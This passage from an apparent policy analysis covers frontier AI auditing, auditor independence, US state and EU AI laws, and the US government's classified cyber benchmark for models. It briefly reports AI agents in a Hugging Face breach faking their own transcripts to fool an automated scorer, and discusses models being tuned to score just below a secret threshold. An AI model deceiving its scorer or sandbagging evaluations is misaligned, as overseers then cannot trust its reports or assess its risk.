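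| 4: very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of the above, with tamper-evident logs, inspections at short notice and tests of the hardware | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

Brundage and his co-authors say the cost estimates are very uncertain. They recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They expected level 2 to become practical by mid-2026. In January they judged levels 3 and 4 infeasible, but hoped heavy investment might make them possible during 2027.

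At level 1, the auditor takes most of what the company says at face value, which is less scrutiny than a reader may expect from the word "audit". The auditor might conclude, for example, that three weeks of testing found no evidence of a dangerous ability. That conclusion is better than the company's own statement, mainly because someone else ran the tests. At level 2, the auditor relies mostly on direct evidence, repeats some of the company's tests, and checks whether managers followed the release procedure. Level 2 is the lowest level at which an auditor would see the record of decisions described above.

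The METR investigation doesn't fit neatly into this scheme. Its access to raw reasoning and staff was in some ways deeper than level 1 requires, but it lasted six days and covered one incident. The cost estimates may also be low, since METR used about $400,000 worth of computing credits to analyse the transcripts, which is within the range Brundage and his co-authors gave for an entire level 1 audit.

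OpenAI's arrangement with four outside organisations, whose terms it published in November, also falls between levels. It goes beyond level 1 because OpenAI may share source code and training data. But according to Sydney Von Arx, not all four organisations can conduct the interviews that level 2 calls for, and none has the internal messages that level 3 requires.

Developers object to deep access mainly because it could expose trade secrets or help someone steal a model. Brundage and his co-authors reply that companies already share such material with financial auditors, security testers and potential buyers. They suggest that auditors work on the company's premises or on monitored devices, and that only some members of the team see the most sensitive files. Company mergers restrict access in this way through a "clean team", whose members read a rival's confidential documents but take no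 part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict. AI software could also summarise material too sensitive to share directly, though METR's experience is a reason for caution.

The auditor would then give the full report to the board, senior executives and sometimes regulators, and would publish a summary with its own statement that the summary is fair. METR did something similar for Anthropic when it read the unredacted version of a safety document and stated publicly whether the redactions were reasonable. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw a negative conclusion, as financial auditors may.

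An audit can also become out of date. Brundage and his co-authors want every conclusion to list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and its safeguards, and to lapse when one of them changes materially. There is no agreement yet on how large a change in a model's abilities should count as material.

### Who pays, who chooses and who publishes

An auditor with excellent access may still hesitate to publish bad news about a client. Philanthropists and AI companies currently pay for most outside assessments. Brundage and his co-authors warn that auditors who compete for contracts from the companies they assess may end up approving whatever they see, as they say happened in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. Banning fees that depend on the result does not solve this, because the auditor may still want next year's contract.

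METR takes no fees for this work, but its independence has limits. It accepted the computing credits from OpenAI, and NPR reports METR's statement that free use of products and access to unreleased models give it an incentive to keep "a cordial relationship with AI companies". METR also shares a building with some AI company staff, and some of its own staff have close personal relationships with people at AI companies. These ties are public because METR disclosed them, and an evaluator that disclosed nothing might look more independent without being so.

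Financial auditors often have to keep any one client below 10% or 15% of their income. Under a 10% limit, an auditor that worked only for AI companies would need at least ten clients, even if they all paid equal fees, and SaferAI found only 12 companies with published frameworks to rate in 2025. Brundage and his co-authors recognise this difficulty and suggest that AI auditors may need a higher limit or clients outside frontier AI. They also mention several other sources of money, including insurers, a levy on the industry and a fund run by a regulator. Insurers look promising because they lose money if they underestimate a risk, but there is little evidence yet about how well any of these arrangements would work.

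A company that pays into a common fund but still picks its own auditor can look for a lenient one. An auditor chosen by someone else has much less reason to please the company. Anthropic's suggestion that a government agency assign the best evaluators at random may therefore do more for independence than a rule about fees.

The right to publish matters most to the public. Developers and evaluators usually negotiate private contracts, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". Brundage and his co-authors would let a company correct errors and respond to a draft, but they want the auditor to record those responses and an arbitrator to settle disputes over redactions. In the Hugging Face case, METR changed the structure, emphasis and tone of its report in places after comments from OpenAI, and readers must rely on METR's statement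 that this did not affect its conclusions.

Strict rules about personal ties could exclude most of the people qualified to audit AI companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* puts the specialised workforce at a few hundred, and many experts own shares in AI companies. It proposes barring lead auditors from holding shares directly in a company they audit and requiring other team members to disclose theirs. Many of its authors work for organisations that evaluate AI systems and could gain business from an audit requirement. People in this field can also move quickly into government or AI companies. Since Singer and colleagues wrote the Carnegie Endowment's report on California's law, one of them has moved to the state office that receives incident reports, another has moved to Anthropic, and one of their advisers has joined OpenAI.

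### Evaluators inside the company, or a body the industry pays for

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators with "employee-like access" inside AI companies to check whether each company follows its own safety practices and commitments. OpenAI promised to do the same. According to Rubio-Licht, OpenAI also backs the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan proposal in the House of Representatives that would require embedded evaluators.

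An evaluator embedded in a company can see things that someone who visits only to run a test cannot. If one had been working with OpenAI's response team on 27 June, someone outside the chain of command would have known about the message board two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. How useful that was would have depended on whether the evaluator could warn anyone outside the company.

Anthropic's first choice of evaluator shows the weakness of leaving the arrangement to companies. It picked Accenture, a consulting firm that was already working with another part of Anthropic to promote Anthropic's products. NPR noted that neither company's press release mentioned the potential conflict. Accenture might still do the job well, but a firm that helps sell a product has an incentive not to conclude that the product's maker is careless.

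In July, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, had proposed a different arrangement, in which a US-led standards body funded by the industry would test frontier models. He based the idea on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. Brokers have to join FINRA and pay its fees, and it can fine or expel them. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees FINRA and approves its rules.

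Embedded evaluators and industry bodies both face a common objection to self-regulation, which is that they put measurement inside the institutions being measured. Embedded evaluators depend on the company for desks, data and usually contracts, and may come to see its staff as colleagues. Members of an industry body could agree on lenient standards, or set rules that suit large companies and burden new competitors. The public would then have the industry's assurance instead of a single company's.

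Nuclear regulation suggests that inspectors' independence depends partly on who can remove them, as well as on where they work and who pays. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at operating power plants and recovers nearly all of its budget from fees on the companies it regulates. The inspectors still have some independence because they are government employees, the fees are compulsory, and the commission moves inspectors to another site after several years. A plant's operator cannot replace an inspector it dislikes. An embedded AI evaluator whom a company hires and can dismiss has no such protection. An industry body would have it only if the law made membership and fees compulsory and gave someone outside the industry control over appointments.

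The two ideas could therefore be combined. A body that all developers must fund could select the evaluators, place them in companies, rotate them and publish their findings. Brundage and his co-authors would add an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that has inspected the auditors of American public companies since the Enron scandal. This overseer could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and they recommend that its board include significant representation from outside both the AI and auditing industries.

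Elon Musk has suggested instead that developers test each other's models. Rivals have the skill and little reason to be lenient, but they might exaggerate a competitor's faults or agree to overlook each other's. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". She would include agreed standards, channels for reporting failed tests to people outside the company, and a duty to correct what the testers find. Without that last duty, companies could ignore even a perfectly independent evaluator.

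### What the law requires

US laws that impose duties on developers mostly leave the choice of trigger to the developer. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) summarises these duties as publishing and implementing a frontier AI framework, assessing catastrophic risks and publishing transparency reports. The framework must describe how the company defines and assesses its thresholds, but the law itself sets no threshold of danger.

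Singer and colleagues explain this design as a response to a dilemma. A government may entrench bad rules if it acts too early, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if it waits. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for better rules later. It also makes some formerly voluntary promises legally binding. A large developer must comply with its own framework, publish and justify any material change to it within 30 days, and not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance. If it redacts a published document, it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the original for five years.

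A company's duty to comply with its framework is weak if the framework is vague. For example, if a company promises safeguards for models that give "meaningful" help to attackers, California's Attorney General would struggle to prove a violation. A company might even write a vaguer framework to reduce its legal risk. Singer and colleagues therefore list the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California still has to make.

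The law does less for verification. Developers must disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their assessments, but they do not have to use any. Developers and the public can report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the law protects whistleblowers who disclose significant risks (Governor of California, 2025). Developers have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The reports are exempt from public records requests, so the public will see only anonymised annual summaries.

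It is unclear whether a breach like the one at Hugging Face would count as a critical safety incident under the law. Three of the four definitions require death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Agents that faked their own transcripts arguably deceived OpenAI, but their target was an automated scorer, and lawyers could easily disagree about the risk. Many capability thresholds are open to the same kind of disagreement. Singer and colleagues conclude that California will need to make sure enough information about serious incidents reaches the government.

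SB 53 has reportedly inspired similar frameworks in New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315). The RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours and creates an office in New York's financial regulator to oversee large developers.

California added two laws on AI verifiers and auditors in September 2026. SB 813 sets up a process for the state to designate independent verification organisations, which ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework* describes as outside bodies with the expertise to assess AI models and systems. This is close to the system of licensed verifiers that Fathom, the bill's sponsor, had promoted. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. These laws could make it easier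 to find a credible auditor, but NPR reported three weeks later that no law yet required developers to undergo third-party evaluation.

Under European Union rules, models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations are presumed to pose systemic risk, and the European Commission can also designate others. Developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Companies that sign the accompanying Code of Practice also agree to independent external evaluations, provided they can find qualified evaluators. Signing is voluntary, and Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed by January 2026.

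| Instrument | Who sets the trigger? | Must developers publish test methods? | Who checks? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, which inspired Illinois's SB 315 | The law sets the screen; the developer sets its own capability thresholds | No, only summaries of risk assessments and their results | The Attorney General enforces; the Office of Emergency Services receives reports | $1 million per violation |
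| New York's RAISE Act | The law sets the screen; the developer sets its own safety protocols | No, though it must publish the protocols | An office in the Department of Financial Services; the Attorney General enforces | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| California's SB 813 | No new capability threshold; assessments concern compliance with state law | It does not centre on publication by developers | Verification organisations designated by the state | None for declining an assessment |
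| California's AB 1405 | No new capability threshold | It sets transparency standards for auditors instead | Auditors on a state registry | None for declining an audit |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | The law sets the screen, and the Commission can designate models; developers set risk tiers under the Code | No, mainly documents for the regulator, with public summaries where necessary | The Commission's AI Office, plus outside evaluators for companies that sign the Code | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
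| White House accord | Each company, through its internal standards | Not among the December milestones | An external auditor the company hires, and a committee of its board | None |

The penalties vary widely in size. BillTrack50 (2025) gives California's maximum as $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company the main duties cover. A large developer could treat that as a routine expense, although it might lose more money from departing customers and lawsuits if a court found that it had lied about safety.

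The White House accord relies entirely on the companies' willingness to follow it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed it on 29 September 2026. Their pledges included working with an independent external auditor or evaluator. CNA (2026) reported that they met administration officials on 3 December and agreed on deadlines. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce a process for controls that stop models from entering other systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and "will aim to" have an independent board committee review their compliance.

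Dates make the accord easier to check than the White House commitments of 2023, because anyone can ask on 1 January whether a company has hired an auditor. Oddly, though, the auditors are due a month before the standards, so at first they may have nothing written to audit against. Each company will then write the standards that its own auditor uses to judge it. The milestones do not require companies to publish those standards or the auditors' terms of engagement, though doing so would at least let outsiders see how demanding they are.

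## When the regulator's own threshold is secret

The White House accord lets companies keep their internal standards private. The US government has likewise classified its own trigger and test for their advanced models, which Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, called for in June 2026.

### What the order says

President Trump signed the order on 2 June. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for measuring models' cyber capabilities and to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. The benchmarking process was to include the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

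Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model it is developing is covered. If it is, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", chosen jointly with the government. This period comes before the release to partners, though some accounts describe it as a 30-day review before public release. The order doesn't limit how long partners may have the model before everyone else gets it. It deals only with cyber capabilities, so the ability to help someone make a biological weapon would not by itself make a model covered.

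Section 3 does not authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", so developers can decline to take part. Just Security, a law and policy journal, points out that the president could not lawfully have created such a requirement through this order, because it invokes no statute that would allow it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for Congress, lists developers' freedom to decline as a possible gap in coverage. It adds that the criteria might be too narrow, or the review too short to find the risks.

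Even the order's public wording is hard to apply, and readers disagree about what it lets the director of the NSA decide. After describing the benchmark, the threshold and the sharing of assessments with developers, the order assigns "such a determination" to the director, who must consult other officials. The phrase could mean deciding where the threshold lies or whether a particular model has crossed it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu takes it to mean both. In a letter to the White House, Senator Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, wrote that the director decides when to share assessments (Budd, 2026).

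### What the government has withheld

Within days of the order, officials told CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, to stop publishing its evaluations, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report of 9 June that Budd cites. He supports the order's aims and the NSA's involvement, but he asked the White House to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible". CAISI had published evaluations of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, in September 2025 and May 2026. Budd argued that its published findings about security flaws helped American businesses avoid unsafe models.

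The restriction was apparently still in place five months later. On 8 November, the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reported that the centre, by then renamed CAISSI, had stopped publishing its research. It had no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials said anonymously that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that officials might change or tone down its findings, while others thought being closer to the president could bring it more money and influence. Some results still reach the public through partners, such as the scores Scale AI published from the chemistry test it built with the centre.

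The agencies finished the voluntary framework by their deadline of 1 August, but the White House didn't release it. The benchmarks and thresholds are classified but the framework itself is not, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that few people had seen the framework, and that officials had generally left smaller and open-source companies out of the discussions.

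In early September, the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued under the Freedom of Information Act to obtain the framework. The act's exemption for classified material should not cover an unclassified framework, so the government would need another ground for withholding it, possibly confidential business information.

The White House had still not released its framework for testing AI models on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), or on 13 October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). It appears not to have done so by early December either. The milestones it announced on 3 December, as CNA reported them, concern the companies' own controls and auditors. The president's new Super Intelligence Force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's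 *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), but nothing suggests that its report will include the framework.

### The case for secrecy

The order doesn't explain why the benchmark is classified. One critic, Hickok (2026), writes in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that classification stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can and cannot detect. An attacker who read a public test would learn which methods the evaluators had considered and could concentrate on others. A realistic test might also use unpatched software flaws, and publishing it would then give attackers working exploits.

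Secrecy also makes the benchmark harder for developers to game. A company may prefer its model to score low, because coverage could delay the model's release to customers. If the company knew the tasks, or even only the pass mark, it could train the model to fall just short.

The US Internal Revenue Service faces a similar problem. It keeps secret the formula it uses to help choose which tax returns to audit, because people who knew it could fill in their returns to avoid attention. Few people regard this as secret law. Auditors still have to apply published tax rules, and taxpayers can challenge the result in court.

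The classified threshold works in much the same way if crossing it leads only to a closer look. In that case, secrecy is fairly easy to defend, and officials can adjust the threshold quickly as models improve without telling adversaries. But if crossing the threshold affects when a company may sell its model, the company needs to know what rule the government will apply next. The tax system has published rules for that stage, but the AI framework has none that the public can read.

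Most of the critics accept that some secrecy is necessary. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), 28 organisations from the left and right accept that the government may have legitimate reasons to withhold parts of the framework, but they want it to publish the standards, requirements, structure and operational details. Londoño (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, agrees that evaluations should not reveal anything that would help someone carry out a cyberattack, but sees no such danger in publishing the definition of a covered model. Paulo Carvão's Forbes column on the order, listed in PulseAugur's *Trump signs AI order for pre-deployment evaluations*, is titled "Right Policy, Unfinished Governance".

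The reasons for secrecy apply mainly to the test tasks and, less strongly, to the pass mark. They don't justify hiding when a review starts or whether a company can appeal, because a hacker gains almost nothing from procedural details such as the government having 30 days to decide.

### What export controls publish

In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) concedes that reviewing powerful models before release is reasonable. She points to US export controls, which have restricted sales of technology with military uses for decades. The government publishes thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key or the performance of a computer chip, so companies can work out whether they need permission, but it keeps its methods of assessment classified. De Mooy suggests that AI developers could similarly use a public screen, based on computing power or capability,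 to tell whether to expect a review, while the detailed tests remained secret.

The comparison is weaker than it first appears. An engineer can read the length of an encryption key from the design, but a developer has to test a model to find out whether it can break into a network, and its result might differ from the NSA's if they use different tasks or harnesses. The nearest equivalent to key length is training compute, which De Mooy herself calls a screen and not "a definition of risk". She notes that further training can change what a model can do without taking it over a compute threshold.

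Companies also design products around published limits. In October 2022 the US government restricted sales to China of chips that exceeded limits on computing performance and on the speed of communication between chips. NVIDIA soon offered Chinese customers versions with slower communication, which fell outside the rule. This is good evidence that a public threshold invites evasion. However, everyone could see how the new chips avoided the rule, and the government tightened it a year later. If a developer built a model to fall just short of a secret threshold, Congress and outside experts would not know that the threshold needed fixing.

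De Mooy proposes five questions that a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress should be able to answer. The order's text settles very little:

| De Mooy's question | What the order says | What she wants the government to publish |
|---|---|---|
| What makes a model covered? | Cyber capabilities above a classified threshold | The categories of capability, the standard of evidence and the way the NSA's director decides |
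| How long can a review last, and what happens when time runs out? | Up to 30 days of access; nothing about when the period starts or what follows | A maximum period, with release as the default at the end |
| Who gets early access? | Partners that the government and the developer choose together | The criteria for choosing them |
| What can a developer do if it disagrees? | Nothing specific | A right to written reasons, a way out of restriction and an appeal to another authority |
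| What will the public learn, and when? | Nothing specific | Annual statistics, summaries for Congress and prompt notice of any restriction |

The unpublished framework may contain better answers, but most of the people affected can't read it.

De Mooy's second answer, making release the default, would change the government's incentives most, because an agency that missed the deadline would lose its chance to object. But a slow agency could then let a dangerous model through. De Mooy would allow the government to continue a restriction after the deadline if it invoked a defined legal power and gave its reasons. The review period should probably start only when the evaluators have working access. Otherwise, a developer could use up the time by supplying a model that didn't run properly.

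She also wants consequences when the government fails to report. The reviewing authority might have to notify Congress or an inspector general, an official who investigates an agency from within. After repeated failures, the programme would expire unless renewed.

Americans for Responsible Innovation instead makes a comparison with banking, where outside auditors know how the rules define a violation. American bank regulators do keep some conclusions secret. They publish the amount of capital a bank must hold, but not the overall rating that examiners give each bank, since a poor rating might make depositors panic. The public can still judge whether the capital rules are strict enough, which it can't do with the NSA's secret threshold.

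### Who checks the government's test

A classified benchmark can contain faulty tasks, as the mostly private FrontierMath did. Nothing suggests that the NSA's tasks are equally faulty, but outsiders cannot check them.

People without access to the classified benchmark also cannot check it for more general gaps. De Mooy notes that many risks come from groups of AI agents that share information and use one another's results. The attack on Hugging Face makes this a practical concern. If the benchmark tests each model only on its own, it might miss what a large group could do.

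Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it. This may overstate the director's role, since the order assigns the benchmark to several agencies, but none of them is an outside check. Liu proposes that the Department of Defense bring in federally funded research and development centres as assessors. These nonprofits, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, do long-term technical work for the government. They have secure facilities and staff with security clearances, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI developers for money. Government officials would still make the final decision.

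The arrangement would resemble FedRAMP, the programme under which outside assessors examine cloud services before federal agencies use them. It would take extra time, which is a serious drawback when the whole review may last only 30 days.

These centres would be well placed to notice a badly designed task or a weak harness, but they would be less independent of the government. The Federation of American Scientists counts their existing relationships with the agencies in charge of the benchmark as an advantage, but an assessor that gets most of its income from the Defense Department may hesitate to accuse the department of favouring a company. The public would also learn nothing new unless the assessors could publish something, even if only how many tasks they checked and how many they found faulty.

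Jake Taylor proposes that the government run public tests alongside its classified ones, which would let outsiders roughly compare a model's public results with the government's decision about it. If the government designated a model that did poorly on the public tests, or passed over one that did very well, journalists and legislators would have a reason to ask why. There might be a good explanation, since the two sets of tests would measure somewhat different things. But outsiders could make the comparison only if the government announced its designations.

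Foreign customers need reassurance too. Hickok doubts that many foreign governments would trust the NSA, an American intelligence agency, to certify the AI systems they use. If the standard were secret, they would have to rely on an agency that may be spying on them. If it were published, they could run their own tests.

The choice of trusted partners needs less secrecy than the benchmark. De Mooy reports that about 100 organisations had early access in August, with no published criteria for choosing them. A hospital or a power company could use early access to find and fix flaws in its own systems, and a business could use it to get ahead of competitors. Liu wants NIST to publish criteria based on what an organisation does. Such criteria would reveal almost nothing about the benchmark, and an organisation that met them but was turned down could complain.

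### The suspension of Anthropic's models

On 12 June, ten days after the president signed the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the version open to the public. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable. In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner writes that it forced both models out of public access altogether. De Mooy says the shutdown lasted 19 days, while other accounts say 18.

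The order's statement about licensing did not prevent this, because it limits only what section 3 authorises. The Commerce Department used its separate powers over exports, and lawyers dispute whether those powers apply. Under American rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner can count as an export even inside the United States. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, people who might obtain controlled information from a model have only potential access to it until the model writes the answer, and the department has previously said that potential access does not count. The department's control list also had no obvious category for the models. The Biden administration had planned one for model weights, but in May 2025 the Trump administration rescinded the rule that contained it.

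The suspension may have been justified. Officials had reason to worry about the models' hacking abilities, and if they believed people were about to misuse the models, they could hardly have waited until August for the framework. Even Conner, a strong critic of the administration, writes that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

Outsiders couldn't judge the suspension because the government had published no level of capability that would lead to one and no test that would show whether the models had reached it. Customers had no defined way to get the service back. De Mooy writes that organisations relying on the models learned without warning that the government could switch off an important supplier.

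OpenAI had a milder version of the same experience. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and said publicly that the government had asked for this restriction. According to the Center for American Progress, Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a wider launch. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day of the limited release, argues that the supposedly voluntary programme had become an involuntary approval system. Conner agrees and sees the action against Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other developer. OpenAI's statement mentions a request but no threat, so its motive can only be inferred. Still, OpenAI had just watched the government shut down a rival's models and would have had good reason to comply.

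The suspension also followed a conflict between the administration and Anthropic. The Defense Department had been fighting the company since February, and the administration went to court to defend its attempt to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk". An observer could therefore explain the export controls as a response to dangerous software or as retaliation. Published criteria would have given people some evidence for judging between these explanations, because they could have asked whether Anthropic's models met the criteria and whether a competitor's equally capable model was treated the same way.

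Londoño points out that when the government decides in secret whether to approve a model, critics may attribute an approval to the company's friends in the White House or a refusal to its enemies there. Conner imagines the government giving one political party early access to a powerful model before an election and refusing the other, though he offers no evidence that anything like this has happened. Secrecy also hurts honest officials, because under the present arrangement they have no way to prove that they decided honestly.

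A right of appeal would help, but the order creates none. Like most executive orders, it bars anyone from using it to enforce a right against the government. The framework is also voluntary, so formally there may be no decision to appeal. Conner wants Congress to let a president restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a power for Congress to overrule it.

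American courts have dealt with a similar conflict between secrecy and fairness. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a company with Chinese owners, to sell its interests in wind farms near a naval site in Oregon. A federal appeals court ruled in 2014 that the government owed Ralls notice, access to the unclassified evidence and a chance to respond to it, but could keep the classified evidence secret. A regulator could give an AI developer the same protections without showing it any classified tasks.

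### A design that classifies only the tasks

Congress could keep the NSA's role but require it to publish everything except the tasks and detailed results. The agency might announce three categories: attacking a network in several steps, exploiting unknown flaws in widely used software, and taking control of industrial equipment. A model would be covered if it succeeded in at least 50 of 100 attempts at the classified tasks in any category. The agency would also publish a cryptographic commitment to the tasks so that it could later show it had not changed them.

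The public rules would also list the possible outcomes. De Mooy's five would be enough: release, release with conditions, limited deployment, a fixed delay to gather more evidence, or restriction under a named legal power. Each outcome would come with written reasons.

A developer gives the agency working access to a new model on 1 March, so the agency has until 31 March. On 24 March, the agency announces that the model is covered because it can attack networks. The agency chooses limited deployment until 30 April, with access for organisations that meet published criteria. After that, the developer may release the model generally unless the government uses a legal power to stop it.

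| Person | What they could know before the review | What they would learn on 24 March | What would stay secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Roughly whether the model will be covered, from its own tests, and how long the agency has to decide | The category, the reasons, the conditions and how to appeal | The tasks and detailed results, except from staff with clearance |
| Customer | That this kind of model may arrive late or with limits | Who gets it first, and when wider release or a stated restriction must follow | The tasks and the score |
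| Legislator | Which dangers the agency tests for, and which it leaves out | Whether the agency met its deadline and gave a reason that fits its rules | The tasks and the score, except in a classified briefing |

Publishing the pass mark would give a developer less room to cheat than it might seem. The developer would know that 50 successes count as too many, but not which tasks the agency would use. To be confident of staying below 50, it would have to make the model worse at network attacks in general. The government should have little objection to that, since the model would also be less dangerous.

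Announcing a government designation would tell attackers that the model is good at breaking into networks. For some models this would be a real drawback, but developers often reveal this themselves. OpenAI announced Astra's Critical rating, so keeping a government designation of the model secret would have protected very little.

The rules would also have to cover emergencies such as the one officials may have faced in June. If the government discovered a dangerous ability in a model already on sale, it could suspend the model at once, but it would have to name the category and the legal power it was using on the same day. It would also have to set a date by which it would either end the suspension or justify extending it. Under such rules, Anthropic would have known what it had to answer, and its customers could have planned around the date.

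Disagreements about the test would remain. The developer might count only 20 successes in 100 network attacks when it tests the model, while the agency counted 63. Because both sides used the same public rule, the dispute would have to be about the tasks, the harness or the model's safeguards. An independent reviewer with clearance could rerun the agency's test and publish whether the results matched.
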